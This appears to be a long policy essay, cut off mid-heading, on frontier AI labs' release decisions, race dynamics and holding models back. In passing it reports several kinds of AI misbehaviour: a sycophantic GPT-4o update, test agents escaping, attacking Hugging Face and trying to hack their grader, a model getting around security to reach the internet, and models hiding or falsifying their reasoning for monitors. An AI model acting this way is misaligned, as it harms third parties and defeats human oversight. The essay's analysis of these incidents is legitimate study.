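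In April 2025, users quickly found a fault that OpenAI's automated tests had missed in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Within days, they complained that the chatbot flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI said that its automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, and that it had no pre-launch test for flattery. It then set out to add one. But some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had launched the update anyway, so a more cautious lab might have found the fault before launch.

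Deployment also shows what criminals attempt, which a lab's staff can only guess before release. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that it covered hacking, fraud, surveillance and work related to weapons. Trent regards Anthropic's warnings about extinction as marketing, but a record of real misuse is useful whatever the motive for publishing it.

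Labs can learn from such failures because the world survives them. If the one-in-a-million fault gave someone usable help with a pandemic weapon, the first few of those 100 conversations might be enough to cause a disaster. A long record without accidents also provides only limited reassurance. After a billion uses with no disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a billion, and a popular model could reach a billion uses quickly.

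Deception is even harder to learn about from users. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction could satisfy its customers for years. Lessons from weaker models may also not apply to stronger ones. In AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Olle Häggström warned that RLHF will probably fail altogether once models are much more capable, however well it works now.

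A lab can also learn a good deal without a general release. In 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's internal tests and attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes them attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded their work. He thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. OpenAI learned about these faults without a commercial release, but the tests harmed Hugging Face, so internal testing is not automatically a safe substitute for release.

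Restricted releases fall between internal tests and general sale. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman said he was increasingly worried about how to deploy more capable models responsibly, and predicted that this would take more granular deployment. The case for learning from use similarly favours giving more people access to a model as evidence of its safety builds up.

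A lab learns about its own model by deploying it, whether or not a rival has released first. Releasing second can even help, because the lab can study its rival's mistakes. For example, every competitor could read OpenAI's account of its flattering chatbot.

### Warning the public

Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an effect because of a large gap between what people believed language models could do and what they could really do. On this view, a launch can usefully warn people about what AI can do, including politicians who would never read a technical paper but can try a chatbot for ten minutes.

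In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No lab paused, but Häggström, who signed, told AIM that nobody had expected an immediate pause and that the letter had succeeded in putting AI risk on the public agenda. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who also signed, thought it had become more acceptable for politicians to discuss the harms of AI.

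Governments acted within months. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading companies, and several labs set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. In *AI #22*, Mowshowitz (2023) wrote of the Forum: "Could be what we need. Could be cheap talk." In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT's launch legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

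ChatGPT wasn't the only cause of this. The open letter named GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched a week earlier. Christiano also thought the public's misperception would have ended soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. If so, ChatGPT brought the warning forward by less than four months.

This has to be weighed against how much a release speeds up AI development, which people debated in the comments on Christiano's essay. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5% after the critic explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that without the launch, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money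 would go directly towards AGI.

The critic also feared that regulation would be much harder to pass once Google and Microsoft had both committed themselves to AI. Another commenter replied that huge companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

To make up for this lost time, the new rules would have to reduce the risk by at least as much as the lost weeks of preparation would have. Carlsmith calculates that delaying superintelligence is worthwhile if each year of delay reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on what one counts as a downside of delay. If a year of preparation reduces the risk by 1 point, the top of that range, then four weeks reduce it by about 0.08 points and 16 weeks by about 0.3. If a year reduces it by five points, the figures rise to about 0.4 and 1.5.

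If Christiano's estimate is right, the regulation plausibly offset the risk from faster AI development, since it only had to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. This is much less plausible under his critic's estimate, which would require a reduction of 1.5 points, a lot to expect from voluntary promises, a revoked order and one European law. Nobody has measured how any of these rules affected the risk.

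Public warning gives a lab more reason to go first than the other two arguments do, because only the first system of its kind surprises people. In an example from the previous section, a rival was six months behind and a launch made the field 25% faster. Going first then warns people six months earlier and brings dangerous AI forward by 1.2 months. The world trades six months of preparation without a warning for 4.8 more months with one. This is a good trade if a month of preparation is worth more than 1.25 times as much after the warning as before it. If a launch speeds up the field by a fraction a, the threshold is 1 + a.

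In 2022 few governments were preparing for advanced AI, so a warning could easily have led them to use their time better. It is much less clear that another launch would do so now. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that by September 2026 worry about extinction had become a mass phenomenon involving senators, foreign ministries and stock markets. He names a researcher's resignation and Amodei's essay as the immediate causes, and neither was a product launch. Anthropic had also alerted governments and companies to Mythos Preview's hacking abilities without putting the model on general sale.

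A warning does not guarantee action either. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later.

Some people still think the public needs to see more. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November debate between forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." That may be true, but public understanding is never complete, so the same reasoning could justify almost any launch. A lab that relies on this reasoning should be able to say what people would learn from this particular model that they couldn't learn from a demonstration.

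### Was time worth less in 2023?

The harm a launch does by speeding up the field depends on how people would have used the lost time. Amodei now wants labs to slow down, but says that doing so "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

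He has some support. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake, although he takes the danger of extinction seriously. Christiano's experience as a researcher also partly supports the argument. RLHF worked in 2017, long before ChatGPT, but an early attempt that year to apply it to language models did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano expected follow-up ideas such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start working with a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger.

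But much useful work doesn't require strong models. *We're not ready*, a 2023 forum post, argued that the information security needed to protect dangerous models could take years to build. In November 2026, Christiano demanded that labs pause until they can secure their models, which suggests that the labs would have benefited from those years. Amodei himself wants more time for public deliberation, and legislators would have benefited from more time in 2023 too.

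Researchers now have stronger models to study, but Amodei admits they still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them, as Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

Other critics think Amodei underestimates how much time safety needs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop and not merely slow down. He scorns Amodei's first concrete offer, which is that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

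Even if Amodei is right about 2023, a launch that year could still have used up time that matters now. Suppose the field needs 24 months to get from weak models to strong ones, and another 24 to get from strong models to dangerous ones. If a launch makes progress 25% faster only in the first period, researchers lose 4.8 months of work with weak models, which Amodei would consider a small loss. If the extra money and competition keep progress 25% faster through the second period, researchers also lose 4.8 months of work with strong models, the months he now wants to gain.

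## Leading the market in order to raise safety standards

Another reason Anthropic sells strong models is that it believes a careful lab at the front of the market can get its rivals to adopt its safety practices. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top". If he is right, a launch that speeds up the field could still reduce extinction risk, because other labs would build their systems more carefully.

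### How a practice spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses "race to the top" to mean that a company shows that careful practices are possible, and market forces then push other companies to match them. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

A lab can raise safety standards by selling good models while following a safety practice that its rivals don't. Its success shows that the practice is affordable. Engineers who care about safety prefer to work there, and some customers and journalists favour it too. Rivals that lose recruits or sales adopt the practice to win them back. Governments may eventually require the practice of every lab, since legislators find it easier to demand something that companies already do.

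Amodei describes the recruiting step most fully. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some practice X, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruits can also reward only the practices they know about. Applicants can easily read a published safety policy, but few would know whether a lab had spent two extra months testing a model before internal use.

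Customers sometimes favor less cautious developers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win sales. Competition for recruits may push rivals to adopt similarly strict filters, while competition for customers discourages it.

Amodei acknowledges that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Anyone deciding whether to launch first should therefore count only the extra influence gained by being first instead of a close second.

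Suppose that being first brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and that a year of preparation reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing those three months then raises the risk by a quarter of a point. If rivals' systems carry a 10% risk, the leading lab's extra influence has to remove one-fortieth of that risk to offset the increase. This is plausible if other labs really do copy its practices. If a year of preparation instead reduces the risk by five points, the lab's influence has to remove one-eighth of the risk from rivals' systems, which would take much more than publishing a few policies.

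### What rivals adopted, and when

Rivals have adopted several practices soon after Anthropic did, but in each case something else was also pushing them.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy tying safeguards to a model's capabilities | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | METR promoted the idea, and the British government asked labs for safety policies before its November 2023 summit |
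| Using "sparse autoencoders" to find the concepts inside a large model | May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024; Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Other researchers had published the method in September 2023 |
| Stronger safeguards against biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI had said in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices |

The timing is least persuasive as evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI in the case of sparse autoencoders. OpenAI published its results on GPT-4 sixteen days after Anthropic published its results on Claude, so OpenAI must have done most of the work already. OpenAI had also been preparing for more dangerous biological capabilities before Anthropic switched on its safeguards.

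The case that Anthropic influenced its rivals is stronger for the first practice. Anthropic was the first large lab to publish such a policy, and its rivals' versions had much the same structure. But METR and the British government might have persuaded OpenAI to publish one without Anthropic's example, perhaps some months later. If so, Anthropic's contribution was to bring OpenAI's policy forward by those months, which could matter a lot if a dangerous system arrived during them but would otherwise matter little.

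In September 2023, when this example began, the strongest model on the market was GPT-4, and OpenAI published its framework before Anthropic had launched anything to match it. So the clearest case of a practice spreading from Anthropic to OpenAI began while Anthropic was behind, which fits Amodei's footnote better than it fits the case for launching first.

California later required large developers to publish safety frameworks under SB 53, a law that Anthropic supported and that took effect in January 2026. This is the final step of the race to the top, and it binds rivals whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example. How much credit Anthropic deserves is contested. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company had opposed SB 1047, a much stronger Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But Anthropic asked for changes to that bill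 in July 2024, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He also says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists points in its favour. Among them are that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices beyond what they would have done anyway, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

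A leading lab's influence can also weaken safety standards. If labs copy Anthropic because it is successful, they may copy it when it relaxes a rule. GovAI feared this would happen when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Anthropic hasn't always pursued the lead openly. Some people believe it once promised not to.

Anthropic's main written statement of its early position is *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. In it, the company argued that safety researchers need to work with large models because these behave differently from small ones. It saw a difficult trade-off. It had to make every effort to avoid research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic said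 that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In these statements, Anthropic expresses concern about acceleration but doesn't promise to stay off the frontier. It did commit to acting as though AI might be nearly impossible to make safe until it had enough evidence to rule this out. If AI did prove that hard to make safe, Anthropic's role would be to "sound the alarm". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wasn't satisfied and asked what purpose selling Claude could serve other than feeding an arms race. The reader thought Anthropic should say so if the purpose was to fund safety research.

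A month later TechCrunch reported on a document in which Anthropic asked investors for money to be one of the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic predicted that these companies "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3. The company described the largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and published scores above GPT-4's on most common tests. Several people on LessWrong recalled hearing that Anthropic would not release a model that led the field. One had earlier relayed an employee's explanation that the company wanted to stay close enough to the leading labs for its research to remain relevant, without taking the lead and speeding up the race. Others reported that Amodei had told Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, that he was committed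 to not gaining any meaningful lead.

If both reports are accurate, Amodei seems to have told investors and safety advocates different things. One participant saw no direct contradiction, since a lab can train the best model without releasing it to the public. That might reconcile the investor document with a promise about launches, but it doesn't explain the launch of Opus. A better defence is that Opus advanced the frontier very little. Anthropic compared it with GPT-4's original scores from a year earlier, and acknowledged in a footnote that people had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4.

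The participants offered memories and second-hand accounts of the promise, but no published document in which Anthropic made it. People may have misremembered "we would rather not push the frontier" as "we will not push the frontier", or they may be correctly remembering a real promise. The published record doesn't show which, but it does show that Anthropic was trying to raise money to build a large lead a year before Claude 3.

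Since then the company has been open about its aim. The constitution it wrote for Claude, which Lansing quotes, calls building the technology "a calculated bet" that careful labs should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. The old dispute still matters because labs are now trying to agree on a slower pace, and a lab that others suspect of abandoning an informal promise will find it harder to convince them it will keep a new one.

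### Distrust as a reason for speed

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the company's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but objects to what their belief in their own good intentions leads to.

Someone who thinks Anthropic will behave better than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify giving up a safety measure that might cause the company to lose its lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification seemed to be needed for any decision that risked falling behind. His two examples of safety policies that Anthropic gave up are its promise to pause and its decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no record of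 a business customer's conversations.

By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. He says the company later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. His account of the early stages is second-hand, since he joined seven months after Claude 3 was released.

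Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese labs better models to distill, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He worries more about Anthropic's attitude toward competitors and China. He calls this attitude dogmatic and hawkish, and blames it for slowing cooperation between labs and between countries.

The two complaints are connected, because Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of the other labs. If it came to think better of OpenAI, it would have less reason to stay ahead, so it has an incentive to go on distrusting its rivals. Zarkesh thinks employees feel this incentive personally, because "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

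Tan's "saviour premium" is the extra reason a lab has to hurry when it thinks it is safer than its rival. The premium depends heavily on how careless the rival seems. If the rival in the earlier example were actually two percentage points less safe instead of ten, the premium would fall from 100 units to 20. A small error in judging a competitor can therefore account for most of a lab's reason to hurry, and every lab that considers itself the careful one can make this error.

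An incentive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. OpenAI or a Chinese lab may really be less careful, and Anthropic's staff may know things that support this view. Zarkesh's argument is a reason to have someone with no stake in the answer compare how careful the labs are.

Zarkesh sees OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses as a test. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so outsiders can use these figures to follow how fast a lab's underlying models are improving. Labs guard the figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch and a step towards a shared way of pacing development. He also admits that OpenAI may expect a rule based on perplexity to favour OpenAI, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Any rule will face reasonable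 objections, and he fears that Anthropic won't be able to tell its reasonable objections from those driven by competition.

### Another use for a lead

Besides encouraging other labs to raise their safety standards, a lead can allow time for safety research. A lab that is far enough ahead can pause just before the most dangerous stage, do that research, and continue only when a rival is about to overtake it.

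According to CA23, Anthropic is really racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, whatever it says about setting an example. On this account, it will then pause to do alignment research, let AI rapidly improve itself, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that changes the whole strategic situation. That is close to the plan Amodei denies having. One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, which would leave very little time to carry out the plan.

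Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause lasting decades but defends a version of this plan as a backup. If the global pause fails, he wants the labs that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as they stay ahead of every lab that doesn't. He opposes demands that careful labs stop on their own with no plan for what happens if the others keep going, because stopping that way would give up the backup for little or no gain.

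His plan gives a lab a reason to lead, but a stronger reason to cooperate with its closest rival. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI is five months ahead of the nearest lab that would refuse to pause. Anthropic can pause for one month alone, or for six if OpenAI joins in. To pause for six months without OpenAI's help, it would need a six-month lead over OpenAI, and trying to build one would probably make OpenAI speed up. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's distrust hinders cooperation, Anthropic may be losing more time through that distrust than it gains by leading.

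In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), is unsure whether a developer can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because it would do so more safely than its competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He thinks Amodei falls short of this duty in public. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him in a September interview whether AI could kill all humans. Amodei's essays calling for laws to slow frontier AI development are at least a partial answer to this complaint.

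### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Amodei defended the strategy in detail in response to a dispute over a leaked draft of a federal AI law, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard, and would make it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly and would revise the wording.

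Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that this reply still avoided the main issue. He listed nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents them with Amodei's answers.

Four of Calvin's points concern speed. Anthropic has its own chip team and $500 billion in deals for computing power, it spends heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business from before his call to slow down. That addresses the charge of hypocrisy but not the worry about acceleration, because critics of the race think a leading lab's ordinary business is what speeds up the field.

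Anthropic ended its promise to pause, and it has a second, weaker framework that places no binding limits on internal use. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

The last three are about how Anthropic deals with the public and the government. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from this claim. After the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated the draft bill. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled these better. The remark about second place also goes further than his own view, since he wrote in November that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind.

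He then gave a list of nine choices from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety:

- helping to pass SB 53 when regulation was unpopular;
- strict biological safeguards;
- keeping Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June;
- publishing a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- a dispute with the US Department of War;
- supporting export controls;
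- refusing to sell to companies based in China;
- extensive risk reports and system cards; and
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei thinks these far outweigh Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly and sees no nefarious scheme behind them, but believes that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic no real choice.

Anthropic's sacrifices are good evidence that it is sincere. They are weaker evidence for the race to the top, which requires other labs to follow, because a lab can give up a lot to do the right thing and still have little effect on anyone else. Amodei himself says rivals use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest competitor, has stopped supporting export controls, moving away from Anthropic's position. SB 53, however, did change what rivals must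 do.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Amodei and his critics agree that Anthropic influences other labs, but disagree about whether it mainly makes them more careful or faster. Some of the evidence people cite doesn't help much to settle this disagreement.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Critics can cite this speed against Anthropic, though Amodei can respond that the public knows about it because the company invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. The estimate doesn't show how fast OpenAI or Google would be moving if Anthropic were in third place.

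Adoption dates would be more informative for a practice that no government or outside group was promoting. "Embedded evaluators", outside experts with access like an employee's, are a fairly close example. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, but the White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry, so a rival that adopts them may be following the government. The accord is voluntary, though, so if OpenAI and Google gave evaluators as much access as Anthropic does, and their recruits or staff had asked for it, that would still be good evidence for the race to the top.

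Rivals' safety spending would show whether they are copying more than documents. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety and delaying its next large training run. If these sacrifices lead other labs to raise their standards, those labs should devote a larger share of their computing power and staff to safety over the following months. If rivals treat the delay as a chance to catch up, their spending on capabilities should rise faster. Checking this would require labs to publish comparable figures.

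The size of the lead matters to both accounts, and estimates of it differ. Amodei describes a several-month lead when Anthropic held Mythos back, while CA23 expects less than a month. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic itself said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of that class. A long lead would support Amodei if Anthropic used it for safety. His critics would be supported if the lead was short and Anthropic kept trying to extend it, because that would put pressure on rivals without gaining much time.

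Anthropic's response to a rule that would end its lead would be stronger evidence for or against Zarkesh's worry. If it published its own losses in reply to OpenAI, or accepted a limit that let a rival catch up, the worry would be much weaker. Rejecting one proposal would be little evidence either way, since every proposal so far has real flaws. If Anthropic rejected several in a row, each for a good reason, and kept its lead every time, his explanation would become much more likely.

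## What happened when labs held back

A lab that doesn't want to hurry its rivals can keep a finished model off the market. Three cases allow a rough comparison, though avoiding a race was the lab's main motive only in the first.

| | Claude, 2022–23 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab withheld | The whole product | General release, but not access for partners | The whole product |
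| For how long | About seven months | Fifteen weeks | Part of the summer |
| Main reason given | Fear of starting a race | Danger of misuse by hackers | Need for stronger safeguards |
| Likely cost | The lead in consumer AI | Fifteen weeks of sales | Time lost to Anthropic |
| Rivals meanwhile | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | None announced similar hacking ability | Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model |

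### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei thought the chatbot was far more powerful than anything he had seen and chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Amodei explained the decision again on a podcast in 2026, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. He had feared that a launch would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once a competitor had started the race anyway, he saw no reason to hold Claude back. He thought "probably the world gained a few months".

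The gain was probably smaller than that. An immediate launch would have started the race at most three months earlier. If the boom made the field 25% faster, as in an earlier example, waiting three months delayed dangerous AI by about 18 days. Anthropic may also have been unable to launch at once, since it took fifteen weeks to release Claude after ChatGPT's launch removed its reason to wait. If it had needed fifteen weeks from late August, Claude would have gone on sale in mid-December, after ChatGPT, and the decision to wait would have delayed nothing. A determined start-up could perhaps have released a rough version sooner.

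The cost is just as uncertain. Perrigo thinks holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Both estimates assume that Claude would have been roughly as popular as ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic lost a lot of money by waiting but delayed the race by weeks. If a little-known company's chatbot would have attracted only specialists, Anthropic lost little by waiting but also did little to prevent a race.

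Restraint can also be a useful signal. A 2023 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a signal costly if the sender will lose something by backing down or failing to keep its word. It describes four ways to make a signal costly: a public promise that ties the sender's hands, costs sunk at the start, costs that fall due in instalments, and early costs that the sender may later earn back. CSET interpreted Anthropic's decision as a signal of restraint, with the cost falling in instalments as the company went without revenue. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that the report praised Anthropic while criticising OpenAI.

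Few people outside the industry knew in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was holding back a chatbot, so the decision could hardly set an example before ChatGPT appeared. It was more useful later. According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim.

Rumours about Claude may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. In February 2023 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had rushed out a chatbot partly because they feared rivals would release one first. The Atlantic reported later that year that rumours about Anthropic's chatbot had circulated inside OpenAI before ChatGPT's launch. If the rumours influenced the timing, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back helped start the race it wanted to avoid. Neither report proves this, and OpenAI had other motives, including getting feedback from users. But if a rival knows a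 model exists and has no promise that it will be held back, the rival may well assume that a launch is near.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It gave staff access to an early version on 24 February, announced Project Glasswing on 7 April and began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. It therefore kept models of this class off general sale for fifteen weeks, and its partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws during the last nine.

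No rival's launch forced Anthropic to end the restriction. By June, Anthropic had added safeguards that sent risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI first reported similar hacking ability, in Astra, twelve weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. In October, by Anthropic's account, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The partners thus had about five months before OpenAI reported a comparable model, and about six before GLM-5.3 came close. That was a useful head start, though defenders need time to install fixes as well as find flaws.

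Amodei counts this delay among the choices that cost Anthropic money. Models on OpenRouter lose their share of revenue quickly, mainly because better ones appear. After the fifteen-week delay, Anthropic could still sell Fable 5 in June as the strongest model available. A lab that is only a few weeks ahead risks losing its whole advantage if it waits that long.

It is harder to tell whether announcing Mythos Preview spurred rivals as much as selling it would have. The effect was probably smaller, because a restricted release gives rivals little output to distill and takes few of their customers.

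The dates can't confirm this. Twenty-one weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI reported comparable skills in Astra, but it may already have been developing the model in April. Fable 5 also went on general sale between the two dates, so nobody can separate the effect of the announcement from that of the launch.

Anthropic could have avoided even the smaller effect by keeping Mythos Preview secret, but then it could not have recruited dozens of organisations to use the model for defence.

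### Astra's delay

OpenAI delayed Astra in the summer of 2026 while it assessed the model's hacking ability and strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. The length of the delay is hard to measure because labs seldom reveal their planned launch dates.

OpenAI was behind Anthropic while it waited. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 since June and launched Opus 5 in July. In the race models, the leader can be more careful when a follower slows down, but METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year suggests that it didn't take the opportunity to slow down.

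The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than one would expect, because heavy use of Astra strained the company's computing capacity in September. A lab loses fewer customers by launching some weeks later if it couldn't have served them all anyway.

That month Pachocki said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that it couldn't solve the problem alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This happened even though OpenAI had not released the model to customers.

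### Keeping a model inside the lab

A lab can also use a model internally without releasing it. Its rivals then lose no customers to the model and have no outputs to copy, while the lab can still use it for research. By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing this option for future frontier models.

Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with that debate for the Axios report. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One idea was to keep frontier models inside the labs and give outsiders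 access only through products for fields such as science, mathematics and business.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Neither spokesperson said which models their company would withhold. Some researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

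A model that a lab withholds from release but uses internally still poses much of the danger. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When only a lab's own staff can use a model, outsiders have little chance to learn of such warnings or press managers to act on them.

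The lab may also speed up out of public view. If a withheld model makes its research 30% faster, the lab will gain an extra 3.6 months of progress in a year. Anthropic's own charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic had released. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress suggests that a rival that learns of such a lead only months later has good reason to doubt any promise to slow down.

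Labs don't keep their internal models entirely secret, however. Mills notes that one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of a research version of Claude that the company has not released. Such a result impresses recruits and investors, but every rival also learns from it what is now possible. A lab that advertises its internal models therefore loses some of the benefit of keeping them off the market.

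Internal use also raises a political problem. In their November essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If the strongest models stayed inside two or three companies, everyone else, including the people trying to oversee those companies, would have to rely on weaker ones.

### Plans to slow down together

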